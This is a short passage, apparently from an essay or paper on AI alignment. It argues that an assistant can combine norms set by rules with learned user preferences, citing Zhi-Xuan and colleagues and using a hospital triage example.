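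Taking preferences into account also protects people from rules that others have written for them. A norm may reflect the prejudices of a majority or the interests of a company, and evidence that many users dislike its effects counts against it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for this, since their ideal assistant still has to learn what each user wants. The two approaches can be combined, with norms setting the limits and preferences guiding choices within them. For example, a hospital could forbid any consideration of patients' wealth and use citizens' rankings to decide how much waiting time and children should count. Citizens who think wealth should count would still have lost a dispute about values when the hospital drew up the rules.
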